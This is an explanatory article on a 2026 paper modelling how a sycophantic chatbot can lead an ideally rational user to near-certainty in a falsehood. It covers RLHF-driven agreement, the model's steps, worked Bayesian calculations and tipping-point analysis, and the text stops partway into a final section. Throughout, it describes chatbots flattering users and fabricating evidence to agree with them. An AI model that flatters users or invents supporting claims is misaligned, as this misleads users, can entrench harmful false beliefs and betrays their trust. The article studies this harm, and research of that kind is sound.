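# The Bayesian user model in "Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians"

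## The question the paper asks, and the ideas it uses

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* is a research paper about how a chatbot that keeps agreeing with someone can lead that person to a confident false belief. Kartik Chandra, Max Kleiman-Weiner, Jonathan Ragan-Kelley and Joshua Tenenbaum posted it online on 22 February 2026. Kleiman-Weiner works at the University of Washington and the other three at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They built a small mathematical model of a conversation and ran it many thousands of times on a computer. The user in the model draws the correct conclusion from each reply, given what she assumes about the chatbot. Even so, when the chatbot always agreed, about half of these users became almost certain of something false.

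Many people already blamed agreeable chatbots for delusional spirals. Journalists had reported on users such as Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, who kept spiraling even after they came to suspect the chatbot of flattery. In December 2025 the US National Association of Attorneys General warned the leading AI companies that "sycophantic and delusional GenAI presents a danger to the public", as Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026) recount in *An Echo Chamber of One*. But Chandra and colleagues knew of no formal theory of how the agreement could produce the delusion. In the informal account, the user suggests an idea, the chatbot agrees, and she suggests it again more firmly. This account is hard to evaluate because a sensible person might discount the agreement, or ordinary evidence might outweigh it. Working out whether the loop leads to delusion, and how much agreement that takes, requires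 specifying what the user infers from each reply.

The closest earlier work was a theory stated in words. In *Technological folie à deux* (2026; preprint 2025), Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues proposed that a user's beliefs shape the chatbot's replies, which in turn strengthen the beliefs. The title borrows the psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other. They also ran a simulation in which one copy of OpenAI's model GPT-4o-mini played an employee whose team had not invited them to lunch and another copy played the chatbot. Over 300 ten-turn conversations, paranoia on each side predicted paranoia in the other side's next message (regression coefficients of 0.37 and 0.45). So two language models can make each other more paranoid. It is harder to say why, because nobody knows what rule governs how GPT-4o-mini changes the beliefs it expresses as the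 employee, and the chatbot's prompts ranged from inquisitive to openly paranoia-reinforcing. Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge that simulated users reveal little about human thinking.

### Sycophancy, and why training produces it

Chandra and colleagues use "sycophancy" to mean a chatbot's bias towards agreeing with and validating what the user has said. Other researchers define it more narrowly. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) limits it to agreement that conflicts with accuracy or sound judgment, and *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) limits it to agreement that is inappropriate in context. The broader definition fits Chandra and colleagues' model better, because the sycophantic chatbot in the model supports whatever view the user has just expressed, even when that view is true.

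Sycophancy is usually explained as a result of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this procedure, companies ask people to compare pairs of replies, fit a scoring model to their choices, and then train the chatbot to give replies that score well. If the raters even slightly prefer replies that match their own views, the scoring model rewards agreement, and training pushes the chatbot further towards it.

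*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provided early evidence, finding sycophancy in all five assistants it tested. In 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's preference data, a match with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which reply a rater chose, although raters also favoured truthful replies. Shapira and colleagues later worked out when training amplifies this preference. Under light training pressure, it does so when replies endorsing a user's false claim score higher on average than replies correcting it.

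Newer data complicate this account but don't overturn it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, at Meta, graded replies in three preference datasets for how much they validated the user. In the Anthropic collection that Sharma and colleagues had drawn on, the preferred reply was the more agreeable one 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote on replies, and only 1.5 in a third dataset, Community Alignment. Much of the preference appeared where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. But when Chatbot Arena users made invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters, the gap widened to 23.4 points, so agreement was strongly rewarded where the reply should have objected. Training may not be the only source of this agreement. The same researchers found that placing a matching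 profile of the user directly before her question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models.

None of this is part of the simulations. Chandra and colleagues set the amount of sycophancy by hand and examine how it affects the user.

### Delusional spiraling and "AI psychosis"

In ordinary use, delusional spiraling means becoming dangerously confident in an outlandish belief after long chatbot conversations. In the model, a conversation is a delusional spiral if the user's confidence in the false hypothesis rises over time, and a catastrophic one if that confidence reaches 99% at some point.

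Chandra and colleagues use "AI psychosis" as another name for delusional spiraling, which is looser than many clinicians would like. Au Yeung and colleagues define it as the onset or worsening of psychotic symptoms in association with intensive or prolonged use of generative AI. They stress that it is not a recognised diagnosis and that nobody has yet shown that chatbots cause the symptoms. The reported cases mostly involve delusions, with few hallucinations and little of the disordered thinking that psychiatrists look for in psychosis. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) had earlier defined it more broadly, to include any "adverse psychological/psychiatric symptoms" that follow heavy use. Nielsen and Osler (2026), in *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, object that this would cover an anxious person whose worry and insomnia got worse but who has not lost touch with reality.

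Clinicians also tend to name several causes. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that a user's existing vulnerabilities interact with the chatbot's sycophancy and fabrications. Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, add that chatbots mirror a user's language and generate personalised content. Of these proposed causes, Chandra and colleagues study only sycophancy, and they study only its effect on belief. They say that they leave out other symptoms, such as spending excessive time with the chatbot or withdrawing from friends. Nielsen and Osler would consider this a large omission, because they think psychosis changes a person's whole sense of a shared reality and that false beliefs are only the visible part of that change.

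### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should move a belief. It is easiest to use with odds, the ratio of the probability that a claim is true to the probability that it is false. A probability of 50% means odds of 1 to 1, and 75% means 3 to 1. What someone believes before the evidence arrives is her prior, and what she believes afterwards is her posterior. The strength of the evidence is its likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The rule is then a single multiplication:

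posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a tenant thinks there is a 50% chance that her landlord plans to sell the house, and this month a surveyor visits. The tenant puts the chance of such a visit in any given month at 30% if the landlord is selling and 20% if he isn't, so the likelihood ratio is 1.5. Multiplying her initial odds of 1 to 1 by this ratio gives 1.5 to 1, which is a probability of 1.5/2.5, or 60%. Another sign of the same strength, independent of the visit, would raise the odds to 2.25 to 1, or about 69%. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each sign adds a fixed amount to the log odds. Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an online tutorial, recommends this form for getting a feel for the strength of evidence.

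The tenant has to supply the likelihood ratio herself, and she got 1.5 from her own assumptions about when surveyors visit. Suppose a friend told her about the surveyor, and this friend knows she suspects a sale, likes to agree with her, and would have come up with some such sign whatever the landlord was doing. His report is then equally probable whether or not the landlord is selling, so the correct ratio is 1 and her belief should stay at 50%. If she takes him for an honest reporter, she will do the arithmetic correctly but still multiply her odds by 1.5.

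A Bayesian also cannot expect, given her own probabilities, that her belief will drift in one direction. Before the month begins, the tenant sees a 25% chance of a visit, which would raise her belief to 60%, and a 75% chance of no visit, which would lower it to about 46.7%. The average of the two outcomes, weighted by their chances, is exactly 50%, where she started.

### Why study a perfect reasoner

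An ideal Bayesian is an imaginary person who assigns a probability to each claim she cares about and uses this rule to revise it whenever she gets new evidence. She never forgets, gets tired or believes something because she wants it to be true. Philosophers have long used such figures, knowing that they exemplify ideals that human beings "could never fully realize" (Christensen 2007, *Does Murphy's Law Apply in Epistemology?*).

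Real chatbot users are not ideal Bayesians, but modeling one helps test whether a user can spiral into delusion without the faults people would naturally suspect, such as carelessness, gullibility or illness. If she can, those faults are not necessary, and carelessness cannot be the whole explanation when a real user becomes convinced that he lives in a false universe. Chandra and colleagues' first recommendation is that developers and policymakers stop treating delusional spiraling as a symptom of lazy or irrational thought.

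Chandra and colleagues also regard the ideal user as an upper limit on human robustness, The Decoder reports in *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove*, which implies that real people should do worse. That claim seems less secure, because an ideal updater gives every reply its full weight, whereas a stubborn or distracted person moves less with each one and might take much longer to spiral, or never do so. "Ideal" also describes only how the user updates. The tenant who trusts her agreeable friend is an ideal Bayesian too, but she is wrong about where her evidence comes from. The outcome therefore depends heavily on what the simulated user assumes about the chatbot, and they test both a user who suspects flattery and one who doesn't.

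This user also differs from a patient with a delusion in that her belief is never fixed, even when it is false and she is very confident in it. The DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnosis, defines delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence", a definition that Nielsen and Osler quote and consider flawed. An ideal Bayesian who is 99% sure of something has odds of 99 to 1, and twelve independent pieces of contrary evidence, each as strong as the surveyor's visit, would bring her below 50%. The model describes how someone comes to hold a false belief, but not the resistance to evidence that psychiatrists see afterwards.

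Psychologists and philosophers were using rational agents this way long before chatbots. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, studied cases where two people with opposite views see the same data and both grow surer. Many authors had cited this pattern as evidence of irrationality, but they showed that Bayes' rule can require it, depending on how each person thinks the data and the hypothesis are connected. Madsen, Bailey and Pilditch (2018), in *Large networks of rational agents form persistent echo chambers*, simulated networks of honest Bayesian agents with perfect memories and found lasting clusters of like-minded agents who were confident and wrong. Broadcasting the truth to every agent reduced the problem but didn't remove it. In most of these runs, an agent took in only views close to its own and trusted them completely. Much like the tenant,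 it updated correctly on evidence that had already been filtered. The philosopher Kevin Dorst thinks this line of work misses the fact that people can often predict which way their opinions will shift. In *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* and the longer *Rational Polarization* (2023), Dorst points out that a standard Bayesian can't do this, because her expected future opinion has to equal her present one. He argues that predictable polarization can be rational, but only if we give up the standard Bayesian assumptions.

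Chandra and colleagues keep those assumptions. Their simplest user takes the chatbot to be impartial, so she expects no drift in her beliefs, as Dorst says a standard Bayesian must. Someone who knew how the chatbot chose its replies could often predict which way her beliefs would move next.

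## The model of one round of conversation

The simulated conversation is about a single yes-or-no fact, which Chandra and colleagues call H. For example, H = 1 could mean that vaccines are safe and H = 0 that they are dangerous. The true value is 1 in all the simulations and the conversation doesn't change it, but the user doesn't know what it is. She assigns a probability to each value, written pₜ(H) at the start of round t, and talks with the bot for a fixed number of rounds.

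Every round has the same four steps. In the formulas, ~ means "is drawn at random from" and ∝ means "is proportional to".

1. The user states an opinion: H*ₜ ~ pₜ(H). Her statement is a random draw from her current belief. If she thinks there is a 70% chance that vaccines are dangerous, she has a 70% chance of saying so in this round and a 30% chance of saying that they are safe.
2. The bot privately collects k data points that bear on the question: Dᵢ ~ p(Dᵢ | H), for i = 1 to k. Each data point is a 0 or a 1, and its probabilities depend on the true value of H. Both the bot and the user know these probabilities.
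3. The bot makes a claim about one data point: ρ = (i, d), meaning "data point number i has the value d". The claim may be false.
4. The user updates her belief: pₜ₊₁(H) ∝ pₜ(H) × Σ p′bot(ρ | D) p(D | H), where the sum runs over every combination of data D that the bot might hold. In words, she multiplies her old belief in each value of H by the probability of hearing this reply if that value were true, then rescales so that the two results add up to 100%.

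Step 4 includes a sum because the user hears one claim and never sees the data behind it. Chandra and colleagues leave this sum implicit in their formula. After the update, the next round begins with a new opinion and new data. Konigsberg (2026), in *The Sycophancy Externality*, wrote a separate simulation from these four steps and got closely matching results for a user who trusts the bot. The description therefore seems complete enough to rebuild the model.

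### How the bot chooses its reply

The bot has two strategies for step 3. Under the impartial strategy it picks one of its data points at random and reports it truthfully. Under the sycophantic strategy it sends whichever reply would most raise the user's belief in the opinion she has just voiced:

ρ = argmax p_user(H = H*ₜ | ρ)

Here "argmax" means the reply that makes the quantity after it largest. With two data points there are four possible replies, because the bot can claim a 0 or a 1 for either of them. The sycophantic bot compares the four by their effect on the user and ignores the data it has just collected, so if its claim is true, that is by chance. This bot is the hallucinating sycophant. A more restricted version, the factual sycophant, can choose only among true data points.

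The sycophancy rate π is the probability that the bot flatters the user in a given round; otherwise, it is impartial. As a rough guide to realistic values, the paper cites measurements of 50% to 70% for leading models. The bot agrees with the user more often than π, because impartial replies can also support what she said. If she considers both possibilities equally likely, an impartial reply will support her half the time, so at π = 0.5 she would hear support in about 75% of replies.

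Neither strategy requires the bot to know whether vaccines are safe. The sycophantic strategy needs only the user's last statement and a correct model of how she will interpret each reply. It is not designed to convince her of any particular view. If she says "dangerous" in one round and "safe" in the next, the bot switches too, and any firm belief she ends up with is a by-product of the bot agreeing with her in many separate rounds.

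For this reason the model fits only loosely into Bayesian persuasion, the economic theory under which Konigsberg classifies it. In that theory, a sender decides what a rational receiver will hear in order to influence her beliefs. The usual example of a sender is a prosecutor, who wants the same verdict, a conviction, throughout the trial. Chandra and colleagues more modestly compare users who know about sycophancy to a judge who can know the prosecutor's strategy and still convict more often because of it.

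### The vaccine example

Chandra and colleagues illustrate a round with two headlines. One reports whether a new study found a link between vaccines and autism. The other reports whether a child had a mild sore arm or a severe allergic reaction after this year's flu shot. Suppose the study found no link, the child had the severe reaction, and the user tells the bot she is having doubts about the flu shot. Her message counts as H* = 0, "dangerous".

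An impartial bot tosses a coin to choose which of the two true headlines to tell her about. A sycophantic bot either tells her about the allergic reaction, which is true, or makes up a study that found a link. If she had said that vaccines were safe, the sycophantic bot would have told her either that the study found no link, which is true, or that the child only had a sore arm, which is false.

The example also shows that the model leaves out much of a real message. "I'm having doubts" is a much weaker claim than "vaccines are dangerous", but the model represents both as H* = 0. If a user says that her parents always thought vaccines were dangerous but that she isn't so sure, the model treats her as having said that they are safe. The bot cannot respond to the hedging in either message.

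### What the user thinks the bot is doing

The user's mental model of the bot, p′bot, can differ from the bot's actual behaviour, pbot. The simulation generates replies according to pbot, while the user interprets them according to p′bot.

The naive user's mental model has π = 0. She is certain that the bot picks a data point at random and reports it honestly, and she reasons correctly from that assumption. The assumption is true of an impartial bot, but when the bot is sycophantic, she misjudges every flattering reply in the same way. Experience cannot correct her, because she gives flattery a probability of zero and Bayes' rule can never raise a probability from zero. She would therefore treat a hundred agreeable replies in a row as overwhelming evidence.

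The naive user is ideal only in how she updates; she wrongly assumes that the bot is impartial. Simulated users in this kind of work often make this mistake. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026), for instance, the user mistakes examples that the bot tailored to her hypothesis for a fair sample of the world. Chandra and colleagues also simulate an informed user, who estimates π as she goes.

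The distinction between pbot and p′bot is easy to express in memo, the programming language in which Chandra and colleagues wrote the model. Programs in memo describe how people reason about each other, using commands such as "knows", "wants" and "chooses". In *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026) propose the language itself as a formal model of how adults understand other minds. They contrast this with the understanding of a three-year-old who cannot yet represent false beliefs. A program about the naive user has to represent a false belief, because her belief about the bot is false whenever π is above zero.

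### The numbers

| Quantity | Value in the simulations |
|---|---|
| User's starting belief | 50% for each value of H |
| Data points per round (k) | 2 |
| Chance that a data point is 1, if H = 1 | 3/5 |
| Chance that a data point is 1, if H = 0 | 2/5 |
| Rounds per conversation (T) | 100 |
| Sycophancy rate (π) | 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1 |
| Conversations simulated at each rate | 10,000 |

Chandra and colleagues chose these values arbitrarily, aiming only for plausible ones, and report that the general pattern of results doesn't depend much on them. For instance, a user who starts out leaning towards the truth spirals less often in every condition, but the conditions still compare in the same way.

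With these numbers, every reply multiplies or divides the naive user's odds by 1.5. Suppose the bot tells her that the first data point is a 1. She thinks an impartial bot would have picked the first data point half the time, whatever the second one showed. The probability of this reply is therefore ½ × 3/5 if H = 1 and ½ × 2/5 if H = 0. The halves cancel, leaving a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the same strength as the surveyor's visit in the tenant's case. A claim of 0 has the same strength in the other direction. The data point that the bot didn't mention has no effect on her calculation. That would be correct if the bot had chosen at random what to leave out, but a sycophantic bot does not, so the omission may carry information that she ignores.

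If the user starts out 50% confident that the vaccine is dangerous, and each of the two headlines is as strong as a data point in the simulations, reading both herself would leave her at 50% because they cancel out. An impartial bot tells her about one of them, which moves her to 60% or 40% with equal chance. If she has just expressed her doubts, a sycophantic bot moves her to 60% every time, and here it can do so without lying, by reporting only the alarming headline. (In the vaccine example, a 1 is an alarming headline and counts against H = 1, whereas in the simulations a 1 counts in favour of H = 1.)

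In many other rounds, the bot would need to fabricate its data. When the user voices the false view, the sycophantic bot claims a 0, but each data point has a three-in-five chance of being 1. If the bot picks a data point at random, 60% of its sycophantic replies are fabricated when she voices the false view and 40% when she voices the true one.

### When a conversation counts as a spiral

In the model's notation, a delusional spiral is a conversation in which pₜ(H = 0) increases with t. This has to describe a trend, because a single reply in favour of the truth lowers that belief for a round, and most long conversations contain some. For counting, Chandra and colleagues use the stricter, catastrophic kind:

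pₜ(H = 0) ≥ 1 − ε for some t < T

The main simulations set ε to 1%, which gives the 99% threshold, and the user has to reach it before round 100. The threshold represents the confidence at which she might do something dangerous, such as cancelling a vaccination appointment. If she starts at even odds and each reply shifts them by a factor of 1.5, she reaches the threshold once she has heard twelve more replies for the false side than for the true one.

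The definition counts a user who reaches 99% confidence in a falsehood and later recovers. It excludes a user who becomes 99% sure of the truth because the bot kept inventing evidence for it, although her reasons are just as bad. It would also miss what Nielsen and Osler call "existential drift", in which a person slides into a private world while feeling that she still shares reality with others. On their account, this need not involve any delusional belief, so pₜ(H) could stay the same.

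### Why does she say what she says?

In step 1, Chandra and colleagues assume that the user voices each answer with a probability equal to her belief in it, which psychologists call probability matching. They need this assumption because Bayes' rule determines what she should believe after each reply, but not what she should say next. The usual alternative is maximizing, or always giving the answer that seems more probable. *Integrating probabilistic models of perception and interactive neural networks* presents these as the two policies researchers most often consider for turning a belief into a choice.

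Batista and Griffiths, like Chandra and colleagues, have their user sample the hypothesis she shares. *Continuous Opinions and Discrete Actions in Opinion Dynamics Problems* (2007) introduced CODA, a model of people who hold graded beliefs but show their neighbours only a yes or a no. In CODA, as *Mobility and Social Network Effects on Extremist Opinions* (2008) describes it, each person instead always shows the option he believes more likely.

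Evidence on whether real people match is mixed. According to *Posterior Probability Matching and Human Perceptual Decision Making*, many studies support matching in tasks such as learning which of two outcomes is more common, even though it leads people to give answers they think are less likely to be right. *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy* disputes that people match by default, and points out that matching wins less often. If one button wins 70% of the time and the other 30%, always pressing the better button wins 70% of the time, while matching wins 58%.

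The best defence of sampling may be that people who are thinking something through with a chatbot do argue both sides. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* proposes that brains draw samples because they cannot calculate exact probabilities, but this doesn't justify the assumption for an ideal Bayesian, who calculates them exactly and without effort. The objection that sampling loses winnings doesn't apply to her either, because she wins nothing for voicing the likelier opinion.

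The assumption that the user samples her stated opinion from her beliefs changes the results. Suppose the bot always flatters (π = 1). A user who maximizes, always stating the view she finds more probable, keeps repeating her first opinion because the bot's support makes her more confident in it. Chandra and colleagues explain their result at π = 1 in much the same way, as depending on the opinion the user first expressed. But their user samples, so when she is at 60% after the first reply, she still has a 40% chance of voicing the other side, which the bot would then support. A calculation from the paper's parameters shows that her first opinion matches her final one in only about 74% of conversations. Half of all users still end up with the falsehood under either rule, because at π = 1 nothing favours the truth.

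At lower rates, the choice of rule affects how many users spiral. With π = 0.3 and no limit on conversation length, the same kind of calculation gives a user who samples about a 17% chance of reaching 99% confidence in the falsehood, and one who maximizes about a 26% chance. Sampling protects the user somewhat because she occasionally gives the bot a true opinion to agree with.

### What the model leaves out

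In the model, the user gets all her evidence through the bot. She never reads a newspaper, asks a doctor or hears her sister's opinion, any of which could help correct a false belief. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, add genuine information of adjustable strength and find that enough of it can reverse a false conviction. In their model, too, the assistant retrieves this information.

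The model also leaves out emotion. A reply is a claim about a data point, so it can inform or misinform the user but cannot praise her. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that chatbots told users that they or their ideas had grand significance in 37.5% of messages. Ghosh and colleagues include a number for the user's love of flattery and treat the naive user as someone for whom that number is above zero. This is a poor translation, because the naive user spirals from trusting the bot's reports and does not enjoy agreement.

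The bot has no memory of its earlier claims, and the user keeps only her current probability. The bot collects new data in every round and follows the user's latest statement, so one true opinion is enough to make it favor the truth. Real chatbots seem to be more influenced by what they said before. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) studied 390,447 messages from the chats of 19 people. They estimated that the chatbot's own earlier delusional messages had the largest accumulated influence of the four pathways they measured. They could show only that the messages followed one another in this pattern, not that earlier messages caused later ones. If the pattern is causal, the model makes it too easy for a user to bring the conversation back to reality.

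A more serious gap is that H never changes and has only two values, a simplification that The Decoder also singles out. The even prior suits a question on which the user is undecided, but not the belief that one is trapped in a false universe, which Eugene Torres presumably found absurd when he began using a chatbot for office work. A user who initially gave such an idea one chance in a thousand would need 29 more supporting replies than opposing ones to reach 99%, compared with twelve from an even start. She would also voice the idea only about once in a thousand rounds, and in nearly all the others a sycophantic bot would assure her that it was false. The model therefore has trouble explaining how a user first comes to take an outlandish idea seriously, though it can explain how an undecided user settles on a wrong answer.

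Real conversations may lead a user to an absurd belief by changing the question under discussion. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* describes chatbots that rephrase and extend what a user has said and tell her that it has huge implications. In this way, a user could accept a series of claims, each only slightly stranger than the last, without having to take an absurd one seriously at the outset. Modeling this would require many connected hypotheses and a bot that could propose new ones.

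Finally, the user cannot choose when to stop. Every conversation lasts 100 rounds, even if she is convinced earlier. Real people can choose, and agreement probably affects when they stop. Batista and Griffiths cite experiments by Rathje and colleagues in which people rated sycophantic replies as better and were more willing to use the chatbot again. Users might continue far beyond 100 rounds if they like being agreed with, or leave after five if they find it tiresome.

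## Why repeated agreement compounds

Every claim shifts the naive user's odds by the same factor of 1.5, so two opposing claims cancel out. Her belief therefore depends only on the balance, which is how many more claims she has heard for one side than for the other. If she has heard thirty claims that vaccines are dangerous and eighteen that they are safe, in any order, her belief is the same as if she had heard only twelve claims that they are dangerous. The balance moves one step in either direction each round, a process called a random walk.

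The balance has to reach twelve for the false side before the conversation counts as a catastrophic spiral. A balance of eleven gives odds of about 86 to 1, or 98.9%, and just misses, while twelve gives about 130 to 1, or 99.2%. Chandra and colleagues don't do this calculation, but it follows from their parameters. With an impartial bot the balance rarely gets that far, because three in five claims favour the truth and the balance tends to move that way. Flattery changes which side the claims favour, but each claim still shifts the odds by the same amount.

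### An always-agreeing bot, round by round

Suppose the bot always flatters (π = 1), and an undecided user happens to open by saying that vaccines are dangerous. If she goes on saying so, her belief changes like this:

| Agreeing replies so far | Odds that vaccines are dangerous | Her confidence | Gain from the latest reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | none yet |
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% | 10 points |
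| 2 | 2.25 to 1 | 69% | 9 points |
| 3 | 3.4 to 1 | 77% | 8 points |
| 4 | 5.1 to 1 | 84% | 6 points |
| 5 | 7.6 to 1 | 88% | 5 points |
| 6 | 11.4 to 1 | 92% | 4 points |
| 12 | 130 to 1 | 99.2% | 0.4 points |

Agreement compounds because each reply makes the next one more likely to support the same view. The user voices each view with a probability equal to her belief in it, and this bot supports whatever she voices. At the start, the next reply is equally likely to go either way. After one reply in favor of a view, the next has a 60% chance of supporting it too, and this rises to 77% after three and 92% after six. Later replies don't carry more weight. The twelfth multiplies her odds by the same factor as the first, and it moves her belief by far fewer percentage points.

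Repeated agreement has a large effect even over a dozen rounds. If a coin flip decided each reply, the chance that the next eleven would all match the first would be 1 in 2,048. For a user talking to the always-agreeing bot, the chance is about 19%, the product of eleven probabilities that rise from 60% to 98.9%. Almost one user in five therefore goes from indecision to 99% certainty in twelve rounds without ever voicing the other view. Half of these users become certain of the truth and half of the falsehood. The other users change sides at least once and take longer to reach 99% certainty.

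### The three links

The user's belief influences her message, her message influences the chatbot's reply, and the reply changes her belief. Agreement compounds only while all three steps of this loop continue.

The first link would fail if she tossed a coin each round to decide which view to express. The bot would still flatter her, but it would support each side equally often, and a run of alarming replies would not make the next one more likely to be alarming. Chandra and colleagues break the second link in one of their comparisons by having the bot invent claims at random rather than to please her. The chance that a claim favours the truth is then 0.6 − 0.1π, whatever she believes, so being misled by one claim doesn't make the next more likely to mislead her. The fabrications still dilute the honest evidence, so bad luck can mislead her, and does more often than with an impartial bot.

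The user makes her mistake in the third link, which is the one she controls because it depends on how much weight she gives each reply.

### What the user gets wrong

The user treats each of the chatbot's replies as evidence about vaccines. When the bot is flattering her, its reply is evidence only of what she has just said, which she already knew. If the bot always agrees, its replies should not change her belief at all, but she updates on each one, even over a hundred replies.

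When a bot flatters most but not all of the time, its agreement carries some information, but very little. Suppose it flatters the user 80% of the time (π = 0.8). If vaccines are dangerous and she says so, the bot agrees 92% of the time: 80% from flattery and 12% from impartial replies that happen to support her. If vaccines are safe and she says they are dangerous, it still agrees 88% of the time. Each agreeing reply therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.92 to 0.88, or about 1.05. Twelve in a row should take an undecided person who knows the flattery rate to about 63% confidence, but they take the naive user to 99.2%. A reply that contradicts her must be impartial, because flattery never produces one, so it has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 against her claim. The naive user treats both kinds of reply as equally strong evidence.

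Batista and Griffiths call this kind of update circular, because the user revises her belief using data that the bot generated on the assumption that her belief was true. They also prove that beliefs don't move when averaged over many users, which seems at first to rule out spiraling. Their bot is milder than the one in Chandra and colleagues' model, because it replies with an example drawn as if the user's hypothesis were true instead of picking the most supportive reply it can. With Chandra and colleagues' numbers, a user who is 60% confident that vaccines are dangerous would hear an alarming claim from this milder bot 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 plus 0.4 × 0.4). She would expect to hear one just as often from an honest reporter. Her belief can rise or fall, but the average stays at 60%.

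But every individual can become certain even if the average belief doesn't move. Batista and Griffiths point out that each person keeps seeing examples that fit their own hypothesis and grows more confident in it, while the population as a whole gets no closer to the truth. If half the users end up sure that vaccines are dangerous and half that they are safe, the average belief is still 50%.

The full sycophant also moves the average. The same user, at 60%, expects to hear an alarming claim 52% of the time, but a bot that always agrees with her makes one 60% of the time. Her belief rises to 69% after an alarming claim and falls back to 50% otherwise, so it averages about 61.5%, a drift she doesn't expect. In principle the extra agreement is evidence that the bot is flattering her, but the naive user has ruled out flattery from the start.

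Kleiman-Weiner, one of Chandra's co-authors, had already studied a related error in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025). That paper models many people who each consult the same AI adviser, which in turn learns from their beliefs. Each person treats the adviser as an independent source, but its opinion already includes hers, so she counts her own belief twice. The adviser then learns the inflated belief, and the cycle repeats.

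In that model, replies do gain weight. The adviser states its confidence along with its opinion, people add that confidence to their own, and the adviser is then more confident in the next round. If the people and the adviser trust each other enough, this borrowed confidence grows exponentially. With one adviser and a hundred people, it is enough for each side to count slightly more than a tenth of the other's stated confidence. Each person also makes her own measurements of the truth, but the confidence she gains from them grows only in proportion to time, so the borrowed confidence eventually outweighs it. Compounding is weaker in Chandra and colleagues' model, where the bot never becomes more emphatic and misleads the user only by how often it takes her side.

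### The tipping point

How strongly the loop pulls, and in which direction, depends on what she already believes. Let p be her confidence in the truth, that vaccines are safe. With probability π the bot flatters her, and its claim then favours the truth only if she has just voiced the truth, which has probability p. With probability 1 − π it is impartial, and its claim favours the truth six times in ten. Altogether:

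chance that the next claim favours the truth = πp + 0.6(1 − π)

If this is above one half, the balance tends to move towards the truth, and if it is below one half, it tends to move away. Setting it equal to one half and solving for p gives the tipping point:

p* = 0.6 − 0.1/π

| Sycophancy rate (π) | Tipping point (p*) | Net false claims that take an undecided user below it | Share of claims favouring the truth once she is nearly sure of the falsehood |
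|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 | 0% |
| 0.8 | 47.5% | 1 | 12% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 2 | 30% |
| 0.3 | 27% | 3 | 42% |
| 0.2 | 10% | 6 | 48% |
| 1/6 or less | none | – | at least 50% |

At π = 1 the truth has no influence on the replies, so truth and falsehood are symmetrical and an undecided user starts exactly at the tipping point. At lower values of π, the impartial replies favor the truth, and she must be more convinced of the falsehood before sycophantic replies outweigh them. At π = 0.5, one false claim lowers her confidence in the truth to 40%, which is exactly the tipping point, and a second takes her past it. When π is one in six or less, the impartial replies outweigh the sycophantic ones at every level of belief. Bad luck may still raise her confidence in the falsehood to 99% for a while, which counts as a catastrophic spiral, but later replies will tend to bring her back.

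The one-in-six threshold depends on how reliable each data point is. If each were right seven times in ten, not six, a user would need a balance of only six to reach 99%, but the bot would have to flatter her in more than two rounds out of seven before any tipping point existed. More informative evidence makes each false claim more damaging and the honest replies harder to overcome. Chandra and colleagues' finding that the general pattern holds under other parameter choices is consistent with this, though the exact threshold clearly changes with them. Ghosh and colleagues also find a critical strength of feedback in their continuous-time model.

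A user who crosses the tipping point can still recover, but recovery becomes less likely the further she goes. At π = 0.8, a user who is 40% confident in the truth still gets a claim supporting it 44% of the time, and one such claim would bring her back to 50%, on the favourable side of the tipping point. Once she is 99% sure of the falsehood, only about one claim in eight favours the truth, and her chance of ever getting back to even odds is less than one in ten million. At π = 0.2, that chance would be a little under one in two, because even at her most deluded she hears nearly as many claims for the truth as against it. The definition of a catastrophic spiral treats the two cases alike, although the first user has almost no chance of recovering and the second may well recover.

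### The same loop can lead to the truth

Above the tipping point, the loop works in the user's favour. She voices the truth more often, the bot supports it more often, and she grows surer of it. She might even do better than with an impartial bot. A flattering reply favours the truth with probability p, her confidence that vaccines are safe, while an impartial reply favours it with probability 0.6. Flattery therefore gives her more support for the truth once her confidence exceeds 60%, whatever the value of π. Between the tipping point and 60%, she still tends to approach the truth, but more slowly than with an impartial bot.

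An undecided user becomes certain about three times as fast with a sycophantic bot (π = 0.8) as with an impartial one, and is much less likely to be right. Starting from 50%, a user with an impartial bot takes about 59 rounds on average to become 99% sure of one answer or the other, nearly always the right one. With the π = 0.8 bot, she takes about 21. In ten rounds, an impartial bot moves the balance towards the truth by about two steps, while the π = 0.8 bot moves it by nearly seven if the user is already 90% confident in the truth.

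This is hardly a benefit to the user, because the chatbot may have invented many of the claims that convinced her, and she cannot tell her situation from that of a deluded user. Both have heard a long run of apparently independent evidence and updated on it in the same way.

### Why certainty is the usual outcome

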